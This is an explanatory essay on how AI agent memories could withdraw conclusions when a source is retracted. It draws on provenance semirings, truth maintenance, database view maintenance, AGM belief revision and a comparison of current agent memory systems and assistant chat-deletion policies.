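A list of contributing sources is not enough to determine what would survive the loss of one. In an example from "Provenance Semirings", two output rows both draw on the input rows r and s, so the list for each is {r, s}. Their expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs, where 2r² means that the query can derive the row in two ways, each using r twice. If r turns out to be wrong, the first expression becomes zero and the second becomes 2s², so only the second row survives. An agent's memory that lists "W, R, E" beside c has the same problem, because the list would be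 the same for E(W + R) and EWR.

An ATMS label is a simplified form of such an expression. Each environment is one term, with no coefficients or powers, and the label omits any term that contains another. In the copied registry, a = W + WR, which simplifies to W. Labels grow so large because the program multiplies out the brackets. The conclusion resting on ten facts with two sources each is a product of ten short sums, which becomes 1,024 terms only when expanded. A program that leaves the brackets in place can still set any source to zero and evaluate the result, but it doesn't have a ready-made list of minimal supports.

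Circular derivations complicate the algebra. With the note N in memory, a = W + R + Ea, because N rests on c, which rests on a and E. Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for a gives (W + R)(1 + E + E² + …), with one term for each possible number of passes around the cycle. Green and colleagues handle such cases with infinite series. If the agent only needs to know whether a has support, the series reduces to W + R, which becomes zero when both listings are removed.

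### Counting derivations, or deleting and rederiving

Databases often store the result of a query, called a materialized view, because recomputing it for every user would be slow. When an input row changes, the stored result has to change too. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gives two methods for updating it.

The first stores with each derived row the number of ways to derive it. In the pump example, a has a count of 2. When W is removed, the program works out that one derivation of a used W and reduces the count to 1. Since a is still there, nothing changes for c, d or p, and the update stops. The program stores only the count, so it needs the query to work out where W was used and what to subtract. A count of 2 beside a free-text memory entry would be useless if the agent didn't know whether either derivation used W.

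The second method, delete-and-rederive, works much as a JTMS does when W is the current support of a. It first removes everything with any derivation from W, then restores whatever it can still derive from the surviving rows.

Counting is faster where it works, but it fails on the ring of a, c and N because the number of derivations there is infinite. Gupta and Mumick warn in *Materialized Views* that counting may never finish on some recursive views (views defined partly in terms of themselves). Delete-and-rederive removes the whole ring and restores only what it can derive from outside the ring. This method is the most used for Datalog, a database language in which rules can refer to their own results, according to *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023), although deletion is often much slower in practice than addition.

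Searching for other derivations can take much longer than deriving the results did. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example in which deriving the original results takes a number of steps proportional to n, the size of the input, while checking whether deleted results still hold takes a number proportional to n². The paper combines the two methods by counting recursive and non-recursive derivations separately. In the ring, a has non-recursive derivations from W and R and a recursive one from N. If W is removed, a still has one non-recursive derivation, so the program can keep it without deleting anything further. If R is removed as well, the program has to examine the ring. The paper reports that the combined methods were usually much faster than the originals, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

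A database can rerun a rule at any time and get the same answer. But an agent's language model derived c by reading text, and reading it again costs money and may give a different result. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a memory detects that a change affects a stored value and whether it then produces the right new value. An agent using delete-and-rederive can restore entries from its recorded justifications, and call the model only for those that have no valid justification left.

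### Sources that are only partly reliable

So far each source has been either trusted or not. Suppose instead that the agent puts the chance that W is reliable at 0.7, R at 0.9 and E at 0.99, and that these chances are independent. Then a has support unless both W and R fail:

1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.97

Since c also needs the email, its support is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.960.

| Situation | Support for a | Support for c |
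|---|---|---|
| W and R independent | 0.97 | 0.960 |
| W retracted | 0.90 | 0.891 |
| R retracted | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| R copied W | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| R copied W, and W retracted | 0 | 0 |

These figures are the probability that at least one environment contains only reliable sources, not the probability that Alder is acceptable. Alder's pumps could be certified even if both listings were worthless. The agent also can't calculate the figures by putting the numbers into EW + ER, which gives 0.693 + 0.891 = 1.584. This exceeds 1 because both environments can be reliable at the same time, and the sum counts that case twice.

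Using degrees of support can lead to a different decision than using the plain labels. If the clinic lets its agent order without asking whenever support is above 0.9, losing W lowers the support for c below that limit, so the agent has to ask. An all-or-nothing system would still order without asking, because the label of c still contains {R, E}.

Suppose the agent had stored only the result, 0.960, and then learned that W was a forgery. Even if it remembered rating W at 0.7, it could not calculate the result without W. With the justifications above, the answer is 0.891. But 0.960 could also have come from W and one other source with a reliability of about 0.868, each sufficient for c by itself, in which case 0.868 would remain. If W had played no part in c, the answer would still be 0.960. To choose between these, the agent has to know how W was used to reach c, which is what a justification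 records.

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, had this limitation. It attached a number called a certainty factor to each rule and combined the numbers as it went along. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains the method with a story about Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The call from Watson, a practical joker, counts for 0.5, and the call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons counts for 0.9. Together they give the alarm a certainty of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Multiplying this by 0.99, for the step from alarm to burglary, gives 0.94. The arithmetic is the same as for the pumps, and it passes on a single number at each step, regardless of where the number came from.

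Heckerman's example shows how this goes wrong when sources share an origin. Radio, television and a newspaper report that thousands have died at Chernobyl, but all three reports come from the same telephone interview. Certainty factors treat them as three independent pieces of evidence. The purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it kept c at 0.960 when R had copied W, since the correct figure would then be 0.693.

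A shared source can also make support look too weak. If the clinic's purchasing policy had come from W as well, a and b would each have support of 0.7, and multiplying them would give 0.49 for c. But a and b both hold whenever W is reliable, so the support for c should be 0.7. An agent that works from environments gets 0.7, because merging {W} with {W} leaves {W}.

Even when sources are independent, more support for a premise should not always mean more support for the conclusion. In Heckerman's story, an earthquake can also set off the alarm. If Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, he becomes more confident that the alarm rang but less confident that there was a burglary. Heckerman's remedy is a belief network, which represents how causes and effects depend on one another and recalculates the probabilities from all the evidence together.

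## Does the theory of rational belief change require recorded reasons?

A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion because it has stored the reasons for it. Logicians also have a theory of how a rational agent should give up beliefs, and in the standard version the agent stores no reasons. If that theory is enough to handle retractions, an agent's memory could omit justifications and rely on a good rule for choosing which beliefs to drop.

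The theory takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, updated by Sven Ove Hansson in July 2026) traces the field to philosophers' work on what makes a change of belief rational and to work by computer scientists, including Doyle, on updating databases. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject through studying changes in legal codes.

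### Six conditions on giving up a belief

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logical consequence. This means that K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from the sentences in A. Such a belief set is infinite, because an agent that believes Alder's pumps are certified also believes that they are certified or it is raining, and any other sentence could take the place of "it is raining". The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idealisation by reading K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has ever thought of it.

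An agent can change K in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from it. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its negation, and is the operation closest to a retraction. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent. An agent can revise by first contracting by the negation of p and then expanding by p, so contraction is the difficult step.

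Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set six basic conditions, or postulates, on contraction:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | The agent no longer believes p |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | No new beliefs come in |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up something the agent never believed changes nothing |
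| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores everything the agent lost |

Recovery is the only one of the six postulates that limits which other beliefs an agent loses when it gives one up. An agent could satisfy the other five by forgetting everything except logical truths whenever it gave up a belief.

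None of the six refers to where p came from, and K has no place to record it. Hansson illustrates this omission with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical, but when they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

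### Choosing what to keep

The 1985 paper also gives a method of contraction. Suppose that K contains only a (Alder's pumps are certified), b (the clinic buys only certified pumps), the rule "if a and b, then c", and their consequences. These include c (Alder is acceptable). The agent now gives up a. A remainder is a part of K that doesn't imply a and that is as large as possible, so that adding any other sentence from K would bring a back. There is one remainder for each way in which a could be false:

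| Possibility the agent now allows for | Keeps b | Keeps c |
|---|---|---|
| a false, b true, c true | yes | yes |
| a false, b true, c false | yes | no |
| a false, b false, c true | no | yes |
| a false, b false, c false | no | no |

In partial meet contraction, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the sentences that all of them share. If the function picks all four, the agent loses b, although the clinic's purchasing policy has nothing to do with Alder's certificate. If it picks only the remainder that keeps both b and c, the agent still believes that Alder is acceptable. The function should pick the two remainders that keep b, so that the agent retains the policy and the rule and has no opinion about c.

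But nothing in K justifies having the selection function pick that pair. If a colleague had vouched for Alder separately, the agent should have kept c as well, yet K would have been the same. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction, so keeping c and dropping it are equally rational by those postulates. *Belief Revision*, a paper on Pollock's website, questions whether a list of postulates is a fruitful place to start.

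Gärdenfors proposed that the selection should follow an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so a law of nature should normally outrank a single observation. Under this rule, a belief q survives contraction by p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In the pump example, c ("acceptable") survives the contraction of a ("certified") if "certified or acceptable" is more entrenched than "certified". If a is the only ground for c, the disjunction is no more entrenched than a, so the agent withdraws c. If the agent also has a colleague's word for c, the disjunction is more entrenched and the agent keeps c. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, provided that someone has built the reasons for c into the ordering.

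### Cleopatra's children

Recovery seems harmless in simple cases, such as when someone stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, then finds it and returns to her earlier beliefs. In Hansson's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, and she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but Recovery restores all her original beliefs, including the son and the daughter.

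The beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter come back because K also contained the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which hardly anyone would count as a belief. It was in K from the start because it follows from "she had a son". The conditional cannot help prove that she had a child, so a contraction that gives up that claim but keeps as much else as possible leaves the conditional in place. Once the reliable source reports that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son, and a matching one implies that she had a daughter. The novel was the only ground for either conditional, but K has no record of that.

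In another of Hansson's examples, someone stops believing that George is a criminal, and so also stops believing that he is a mass murderer. This person then learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery brings back the belief that George is a mass murderer. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake. If the forged page W had listed Alder's pumps as certified for both home and hospital use, and the agent had stopped believing that they were certified at all, a reliable report that they were certified for home use would bring back the belief that they were certified for hospital use.

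Logicians have not found a good replacement for Recovery. One candidate, core-retainment, lets the agent lose q only if q contributed in some way to K's implying p. For contraction on belief sets it implies Recovery, though it looks weaker. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that doesn't satisfy Recovery. But under severe withdrawal, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them forces the agent to give up the other. Someone who thinks that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Hansson still lists it as an open problem to find a plausible contraction for belief sets that doesn't satisfy Recovery.

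### Belief bases

The Cleopatra problem disappears if the agent stops treating every consequence of its beliefs as a belief in its own right. A belief base is the finite set of beliefs that an agent holds in their own right. The agent derives its other beliefs from this base and keeps each one only as long as the base implies it.

The reader's base contains two sentences, that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter. Each implies that she had a child, so giving up the belief that she had a child means removing both. The reader also loses the belief "if she had a child, she had a son", because it was never in the base and followed only from the sentence that she had a son. When the reliable source reports that she had a child, the base contains only that report.

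Recovery fails for belief bases, and a postulate called relevance limits losses instead. It allows contraction by p to remove q only if q could help to imply p. More exactly, some subset of the base must contain everything the agent keeps and not imply p, but imply p once q is added. The clinic's policy b can't help to imply that Alder's pumps are certified, so contraction by a must keep b. Any selection function that removes b, as the choice of all four remainders did, violates relevance.

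Kernel contraction finds the minimal sets of basic beliefs that imply the unwanted sentence, called kernels, and removes at least one member of each. Suppose the purchasing agent's base contains the beliefs that W, R and E are reliable, along with rules that lead from these to a, b and c. If the agent treats the rules as fixed, the kernels for c are {W, E} and {R, E}, the same sets an ATMS would list in the label of c. To give up c, the agent can drop its trust in the email E, or in both W and R. Kernel contractions on a base include every partial meet contraction and some others.

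Bernhard Nebel brought this work closer to AI programs. Nebel (1989) observed that the theory of epistemic change had no counterpart to reason maintenance, which AI researchers considered essential, and set out to reconstruct the revision of stored sentences in terms of what an agent knows. Nebel's theory ranks the sentences in a base by "epistemic relevance", which works like entrenchment but doesn't have to respect the logical relations between sentences. Checking those relations would take a lot of computation.

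### Giving up a source and giving up a sentence

Contraction starts with a sentence to be removed and selects which basic beliefs to give up so that it no longer follows. When a source is retracted, the agent instead has to determine which conclusions still follow without it. A conclusion with a second, independent support survives the retraction, whereas contracting by that conclusion would mean giving up beliefs from the second support too.

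If the agent responds to the forgery by contracting by a, the kernels are {W} and {R}. It has to break both, so it gives up its trust in the registry, although no one has questioned it. It then loses a, c, d and p, and the clinic doesn't get its pumps. If it contracts by "W is reliable" instead, only that belief leaves the base. The remaining sentences still imply a by way of R, so the plan to order stands.

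A belief base can therefore produce the result the clinic needs without a separate list of justifications, but only under two conditions. The first is that derived entries stay out of the base. A language-model agent that writes "Alder is acceptable" into the same store as its web pages and emails, without marking it as a conclusion, is in Abe's position and will keep the conclusion after the ground for it is withdrawn.

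The theory also requires a way to work out which conclusions still follow. It leaves this to logic and ignores the computation involved. The agent in the example needs the rule "if W is reliable, then a" in its base, and such rules are justifications written as sentences. Without them, the agent has to use its language model to check, for every derived entry, whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the remaining sources.

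### What people do when their evidence collapses

The philosophical debate over recorded reasons is between foundations and coherence theories, both described in Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992). In a foundations theory, an agent should hold a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. Critics treat Doyle's truth maintenance system as the standard example. In a coherence theory, where a belief came from doesn't matter. The agent keeps any belief that fits with the others and changes as little as it can, as in AGM. Hansson warns against the common practice of matching belief bases with foundations theories and belief sets with coherence theories. A coherentist who thinks that beliefs support one another hardly means that "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" supports anything when one believes it only because one believes that Paris is the capital.

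Gilbert Harman attacked the foundations theory in *Change in View* (1986). By Doyle's account, he argued that people seldom keep track of why they believe things, so they can't tell when new evidence has undermined one of their beliefs. Harman did not think this made them irrational because, in his view, a person may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to", and forgetting the original evidence is not such a reason.

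The evidence came from psychology. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and heard after each note whether they were right. This feedback was false, because the researchers had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. A third of the participants heard that they had 10 of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24, according to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*. To give the scores meaning, the researchers also told participants that the average was about 16, according to KevinMD's *The power of first impressions* (2023).

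The researchers then told some participants that the scores had been random, which the participants understood and accepted. Even so, those who had "succeeded" continued to rate their ability more highly, and to expect better results in future, than those who had "failed". The second experiment also included a fuller "process" debriefing, which explained how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited, and this generally removed them. The impressions that persisted were of other people's ability as well as the participants' own.

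The task was new to the participants, so the scores were nearly their only evidence, and the debriefing identified exactly which evidence was worthless. A mind that stored and used justifications should have dropped the impression at once. The experiments are good evidence for Harman's description of people, but they don't show that people manage well this way, because the participants were still influenced by scores they agreed meant nothing. Similarly, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) cite research in which evidence that jurors had been told to disregard still affected their verdicts.

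Harman's principle also allows reasons to matter. Learning that the scores were random gives someone a special reason to doubt their impression only if they know that the impression came from the scores. Likewise, an agent can treat the news about W as a reason to doubt that Alder is acceptable only if it knows that W contributed to that conclusion.

### Gärdenfors on cost, and Doyle's reply

Gärdenfors added a practical argument against recording reasons in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990. Doyle quotes its central claim that "It is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors argued that justifications rarely fail, so most of an agent's beliefs will remain justified whether or not it checks, and the benefit of keeping records is too small to warrant the effort. He also suspected that an agent with an entrenchment ordering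 wouldn't need the records, because it could infer its reasons from the ordering.

In one of Gärdenfors's examples, an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar, who wears his hat when it rains, is wearing his hat. The agent then stops believing that it is raining. If rain is Oscar's only reason to wear a hat, "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" is more entrenched than "it is raining or Oscar has his hat on", and the agent also gives up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat. If Oscar wears his hat whatever the weather, the order is reversed and the agent keeps that belief. Gärdenfors takes his definition of a reason from Wolfgang Spohn: one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second.

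That definition fails for the purchasing agent. W and R each support a independently, so the agent can give up either one and still believe a. By Spohn's test, neither is a reason for a. Doyle makes this objection with an abstract case of two independent supports, and doubts that any definition that compares only the two beliefs and their logical combinations could avoid it. Gärdenfors conceded that the definition can make three beliefs reasons for one another in a circle. Doyle adds that entrenchment can't represent a reason that is temporarily inactive. AGM gives the same lowest rank to everything the agent doesn't believe, whereas a JTMS keeps the justification for c while c is OUT.

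Doyle responds to the psychological evidence by arguing that an AI system doesn't have to imitate people. People may well prefer a program that reasons differently if they do better with it than on their own. He also points out that a program can record reasons without using all of them. He and Michael Wellman had designed a system that consulted its records only when doing so seemed worthwhile. Whether an agent should record its reasons is therefore a separate question from whether it should drop every belief that lacks one, though the debate had treated them as the same.

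Doyle even shows how a JTMS could follow Harman's principle. For each belief α, the problem solver adds a default:

⟨∅ | "α has been directly challenged" → α⟩

Under this default, any belief the agent has adopted stays IN until someone disputes it. In the pump example, W and R both turn out to be worthless, but nobody has challenged c, d or p directly, so all three stay IN and the agent places the order. For conclusions to be withdrawn along with their sources, the agent has to do without this default, at least for derived entries.

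Doyle also argues that Gärdenfors never worked out how much computation is involved. Updating a JTMS is fast if no justification has an out-list, but Gärdenfors and Makinson's method of storing an entrenchment ordering needs a list whose length generally grows exponentially with the size of the belief base. For twenty independent facts, the list has about a million items. If the ordering never changes, a revision can therefore take more computation than it would with simple justifications. If the ordering changes with every new inference, somebody has to update it. Updating an ordering that contained all the information in the reasons would take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves.

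Recording reasons also takes less work than updating an entrenchment ordering. When an agent infers c from a and b, it can record just that. To update an ordering, it would have to decide where c and many combinations of c with other sentences rank among everything else it believes. The usual criteria for ranking beliefs, such as recency, specificity and the authority of the source, often leave pairs unranked or conflict with one another, and no fixed ordering can express a majority vote.

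Some of Gärdenfors's argument still holds. Doyle compares how much computation it takes to use reasons and orderings once the agent has them, but he does not show that retractions are common enough to justify recording reasons for every belief. A household assistant that remembers someone's taste in films may never need recorded reasons. One bad source can do more harm when an agent relies on web pages to spend a clinic's money.

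Gärdenfors and Doyle also left open how the coherence and foundations theories relate mathematically. Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that they are equivalent. The proof implies that two methods of default reasoning, David Poole's system and Yoav Shoham's preferential logic, can represent exactly the same patterns of inference.

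The equivalence settles the dispute about which rational patterns of belief change each theory can express, since both can express the same ones. It doesn't settle the questions of efficiency and convenience that Doyle discussed, because two equivalent representations can differ greatly in size and in how hard they are to construct. An agent that derived c from a and b already has a justification to store, but it would have to construct the matching entrenchment ordering and would need to know the justification to do so.

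### Kumiho, an agent memory built on AGM

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to Kumiho, a memory system that agents can use through a cloud service. Each item in Kumiho, such as a user's colour preference, has a series of revisions that never change once written. Movable tags mark the current revisions, and the contents of all tagged revisions make up the belief base. To revise a belief, Kumiho writes a new revision, links it to the old one and moves the tag. To contract by a belief, it removes the tags from every revision that contains it and hides the item from ordinary searches, though an operator can still read the old text.

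Park proves results for a very simple logic. Its basic sentences are triples of an item, a property and a value, such as "colour preference, summary, warm tones". No triple implies or contradicts any other. Flouris and colleagues proved in 2005 that description logics, which underlie a common language for web ontologies, can't satisfy the AGM revision postulates. Park deliberately uses a simpler logic to avoid the features that cause this problem.

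Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies five basic postulates for revision (success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality) and two for contraction (relevance and core-retainment). Whether it satisfies two further postulates, which concern revision by conjunctions, remains open. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of the seven claimed postulates.

The proofs of relevance and core-retainment have a gap. Suppose one revision contains two triples, A and B. When Kumiho contracts by A, it removes the tag from the whole revision, so B disappears too. Relevance allows this only if B could help to imply A, which is impossible when all triples are independent. Park concedes that putting B back does not by itself restore A, but argues that B's removal is connected to A because they were stored together. This condition is weaker than Hansson's. An agent using Kumiho could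 lose a sound fact because it shared a revision with an unsound one.

Park mentions that storing beliefs with only one triple in each item would close the gap. Contraction by A then removes only A.

Under this option, with one triple in each item, Recovery holds for every stored triple, because removing A and adding it again restores the original base exactly. Yet Park rejects the postulate on principle. In Park's example, a revision contains A, B and C. Contracting by A removes all three, and adding A again in a new revision doesn't bring back B or C. Kumiho therefore breaks Recovery for the same reason that it breaks relevance, which is that it removes B and C along with A. An operator who wants B and C back can move the tag to the old revision, which leaves a trace in the history. Not restoring them automatically is right in the Cleopatra case, because a new entry saying that she had a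 child should not revive the novel's son and daughter.

Vacuity has a different problem. In Park's worked example, a user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the old preference. In the formal logic, however, the two triples are independent and therefore consistent, so vacuity requires the agent to keep both. Replacing the preference is clearly sensible, but the logic is too simple to express that the two preferences conflict. Park's consistency result for single triples also offers little protection, because no set of triples can be inconsistent in this logic.

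Kumiho records dependencies, which AGM doesn't require. An edge called "Depends_On" links a conclusion to something its validity depends on. When a belief changes, a function called AnalyzeImpact follows these edges, by default up to ten steps, and returns the entries that may need review. In the worked example, it finds an earth-tone palette that the agent had chosen because of the preference for warm tones. The agent then decides whether to change the palette. The palette stays in the belief base unless the agent changes it, because following edges never alters what the agent believes.

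Each edge joins one revision to another, and the formal model has no way to group edges into alternative justifications. If the purchasing agent kept its memory in Kumiho, a would have an edge to W and another to R. The edges would look the same whether a needed both sources or just one of them. After the forgery was discovered, AnalyzeImpact would return a, c, d and p whether or not the registry supported them, and the agent would have to reread the entries to find that R was enough.

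## What do present agent memories record about where a belief came from?

Kumiho's "Depends_On" edges are unusual because most agent memories in use today store either no link between a conclusion and its grounds or a link with a weaker meaning. This difference affects which conclusions a system can withdraw when their source is retracted.

### Three meanings of a link

A link between two entries can mean "related to", as between a, the entry about Alder's certificate, and the note about another maker's certified pumps. Neither gives the agent any reason to believe the other. A link can also mean "extracted from", as when the agent took a from the web page W. Or it can mean "depends on", as when the agent would have to withdraw c (Alder is acceptable) if it withdrew a.

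A belief extracted from a source would not always have to be withdrawn without it, though this is often the case for facts copied straight from the source. If the registry R also lists Alder, for example, a came from W but no longer needs it. The record can also miss a dependence, as it does with c. The agent inferred c and wrote it in a message, so a program that records where it found each text will give that message as the origin of c and leave out W.

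To compare the designs, suppose there is no registry and the agent learns that W is a forgery. It should then withdraw c.

### Memories that keep the fact and drop its origin

MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues published in 2023 and later developed into the product Letta, gives the language model functions for editing its own memory. The model can add to or replace parts of a short block of notes that is always in the context window, and it can write longer notes to a searchable store. When the context window fills up, a running summary replaces old messages, but their full text stays in a database that the model can search.

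A line in the notes has no link to the messages it was based on. If the model has written "Alder is acceptable", the line stays until the model changes it. The model could search the old messages to find out how it reached that view, but something would first have to prompt it to check.

Mem0, as Prateek Chhikara and colleagues described it in 2025, edits its memory in a separate step. After each exchange, a language model extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system retrieves the most similar stored entries, and the model adds the fact, updates or deletes an old entry, or does nothing. Mem0 therefore deletes an entry only if the search returns it and the model classifies the new fact as contradicting it. "W is a forgery" contradicts neither a nor c, so Mem0 would probably add it as a new entry and keep both.

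Both designs often fail even on plain contradictions. *EMIR²* (2026) reports results for six memory systems on MemConflict, a test built from conflicting memories. When a later memory replaced an earlier one, Mem0 led to a correct answer 12% of the time and Letta 40%. The best of the six, LangMem, reached 50%.

Despite its name, *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* also filters entries as they arrive. It verifies incoming text before storing it and puts contested content in a "flagged bin". This could keep W out if the forgery were obvious on the first day. A truth maintenance system deals with sources that looked sound when the agent read them.

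### Notes linked because they are similar

A-MEM, by Wujiang Xu and colleagues (2025), stores each memory as a note with a timestamp, keywords, tags and a short description. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours by comparing vectors and uses a language model to select which ones to link to it. Liu and colleagues list A-MEM and a graph version of Mem0 among the systems that use a model to generate links in this way.

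A-MEM would probably link c to a, because both are about Alder's pumps. It would probably also link the price list and the note about the other maker to a. A program that withdrew everything linked to a would therefore lose sound entries, and it could not use the links to single out c.

A-MEM also lets the model rewrite the descriptions and tags of a new note's neighbours. Suppose the note from W leads the model to redescribe the email about purchasing as "a policy that Alder meets". Deleting the note from W would leave that description in place, on an entry whose own source is sound.

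### Facts traced to the messages they came from

Zep, which Preston Rasmussen and colleagues described in 2025, runs on an open-source program called Graphiti. It stores each incoming message or document unaltered as an "episode". A language model then extracts facts, and each fact keeps links to the episodes that mention it. Zep also stores when a fact became true, when it stopped being true, and when the system recorded each of these changes. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep ends the old fact's period of validity and keeps its text.

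Recording the date when something stopped being valid works for a certificate that lapsed in June. It works less well for a forged certificate, which was never valid, because only the agent's reason to believe in it ended.

A program can follow Zep's links from W to a and check whether another episode also mentions a. But the links from c lead to the episode in which the agent said that Alder was acceptable. Zep also writes summaries of entities and groups of entities. These summaries blend many facts, so removing one fact doesn't by itself remove the words it contributed.

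*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which keeps raw text beneath its summaries for a different reason. An agent has to decide what to put in a summary before it knows what anyone will ask. If it shortens "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", it can't later say whether a snack is safe. TierMem splits the full history into unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages behind it. A small model judges whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages and can write what it finds back as a new summary with its own links.

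On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% correctly. Summaries alone gave 75.5%, and reading the raw pages every time gave 87.3% but used more than twice as many input tokens. Without the links, the system had to search all the pages, and its accuracy fell slightly, to 83.6%.

These results are about finding lost detail, and LoCoMo contains no retractions. If W were retracted, a program could use the links to list every summary that cites the page containing W. Some of those summaries may come from other text on that page, and c would again point to the page where the agent stated it.

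Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar split. One program appends to a permanent source record. Another distils that record into a store, where each item is saved with its provenance and the version of the extraction that produced it. If the format changes, the second program rebuilds the store from the record.

To remove everything that came from W by rebuilding the store, the program has to leave out both W and the agent's own conclusions, as with a belief base. The record of an agent's work contains the agent's own messages, so if the program leaves out only W and one of those messages reads "Alder is acceptable", the rebuilt store will still contain c.

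### Conclusions that cite their evidence

Of the early designs, the memory of the simulated villagers in *Generative Agents* came closest to recording justifications. When enough important events had accumulated, the program prompted the language model to generate questions about them, fetched the relevant records, and prompted it again for conclusions that cited those records. With this method, the purchasing agent would store c with pointers to a and b.

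Like Kumiho's edges, these pointers don't show whether c needs both records or just one. The program never used the pointers to withdraw anything, because its villagers could not learn that a record was worthless.

| Design | What its links mean | What a conflicting entry changes | Does c go once W is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT, Letta | No links from notes to messages | The model may edit its notes | Only if the model thinks of it |
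| Mem0 (2025) | No links to grounds | The model may update or delete similar entries | Only if the search returns c and the model deletes it |
| A-MEM | Related to | The model may redescribe neighbouring notes | No |
| Zep | Extracted from | The old fact's validity ends | No, c points to the agent's own message |
| TierMem | Extracted from | The system adds or merges summaries | No, for the same reason |
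| Generative Agents | Cited as evidence | Nothing | No, but a program could find c |
| Kumiho | Depends on | A tag moves to the new revision | Not by itself, but a function lists c for review |

The last column follows from each system's design. It is consistent with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which six existing memory systems left most of the affected entries in use.

### What happens when a user deletes a chat

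A version of this problem arises when a user deletes a conversation with a consumer assistant. The companies' help pages show how much of what the assistant remembered from the chat is deleted with it. Deleting a chat is not quite a retraction, because the user may be tidying up and may want the assistant to keep remembering a peanut allergy.

Claude now saves memories as separate topics while the user is chatting, and it can use a fact in the very next conversation. As of 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a chat does not remove the memory entries that came from it, and the user has to delete those one by one. The older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still had, stored a summary with each chat, deleted the two together, and updated its overall picture of the user within 24 hours.

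ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chat history. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, warns that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete both the chat and the memory, and also remove the fact from the memory summary, other chats, library files and connected apps. ChatGPT can help the user find these sources by listing the chats, files or emails that shaped a personalised answer, but OpenAI says the list may be incomplete.

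Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using information in it to personalise answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026, version of 26 October). Instructions that the user has asked Gemini to save remain until the user deletes them. If the information came from a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, deleting it in that app may have no effect for days. According to a Google help page from March 2026, *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also deletes documents and apps created in it. Whether a document is deleted under this rule depends on where Gemini made it, regardless of what information it is based on.

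A user can also correct a remembered fact in ChatGPT or Claude, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that the correction changes other entries the assistant had based on that fact.

### STALE: noticing that a memory no longer holds

All these designs rely on somebody saying that an entry is wrong. The STALE benchmark tests whether an assistant can notice a wrong entry without being told, for example when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

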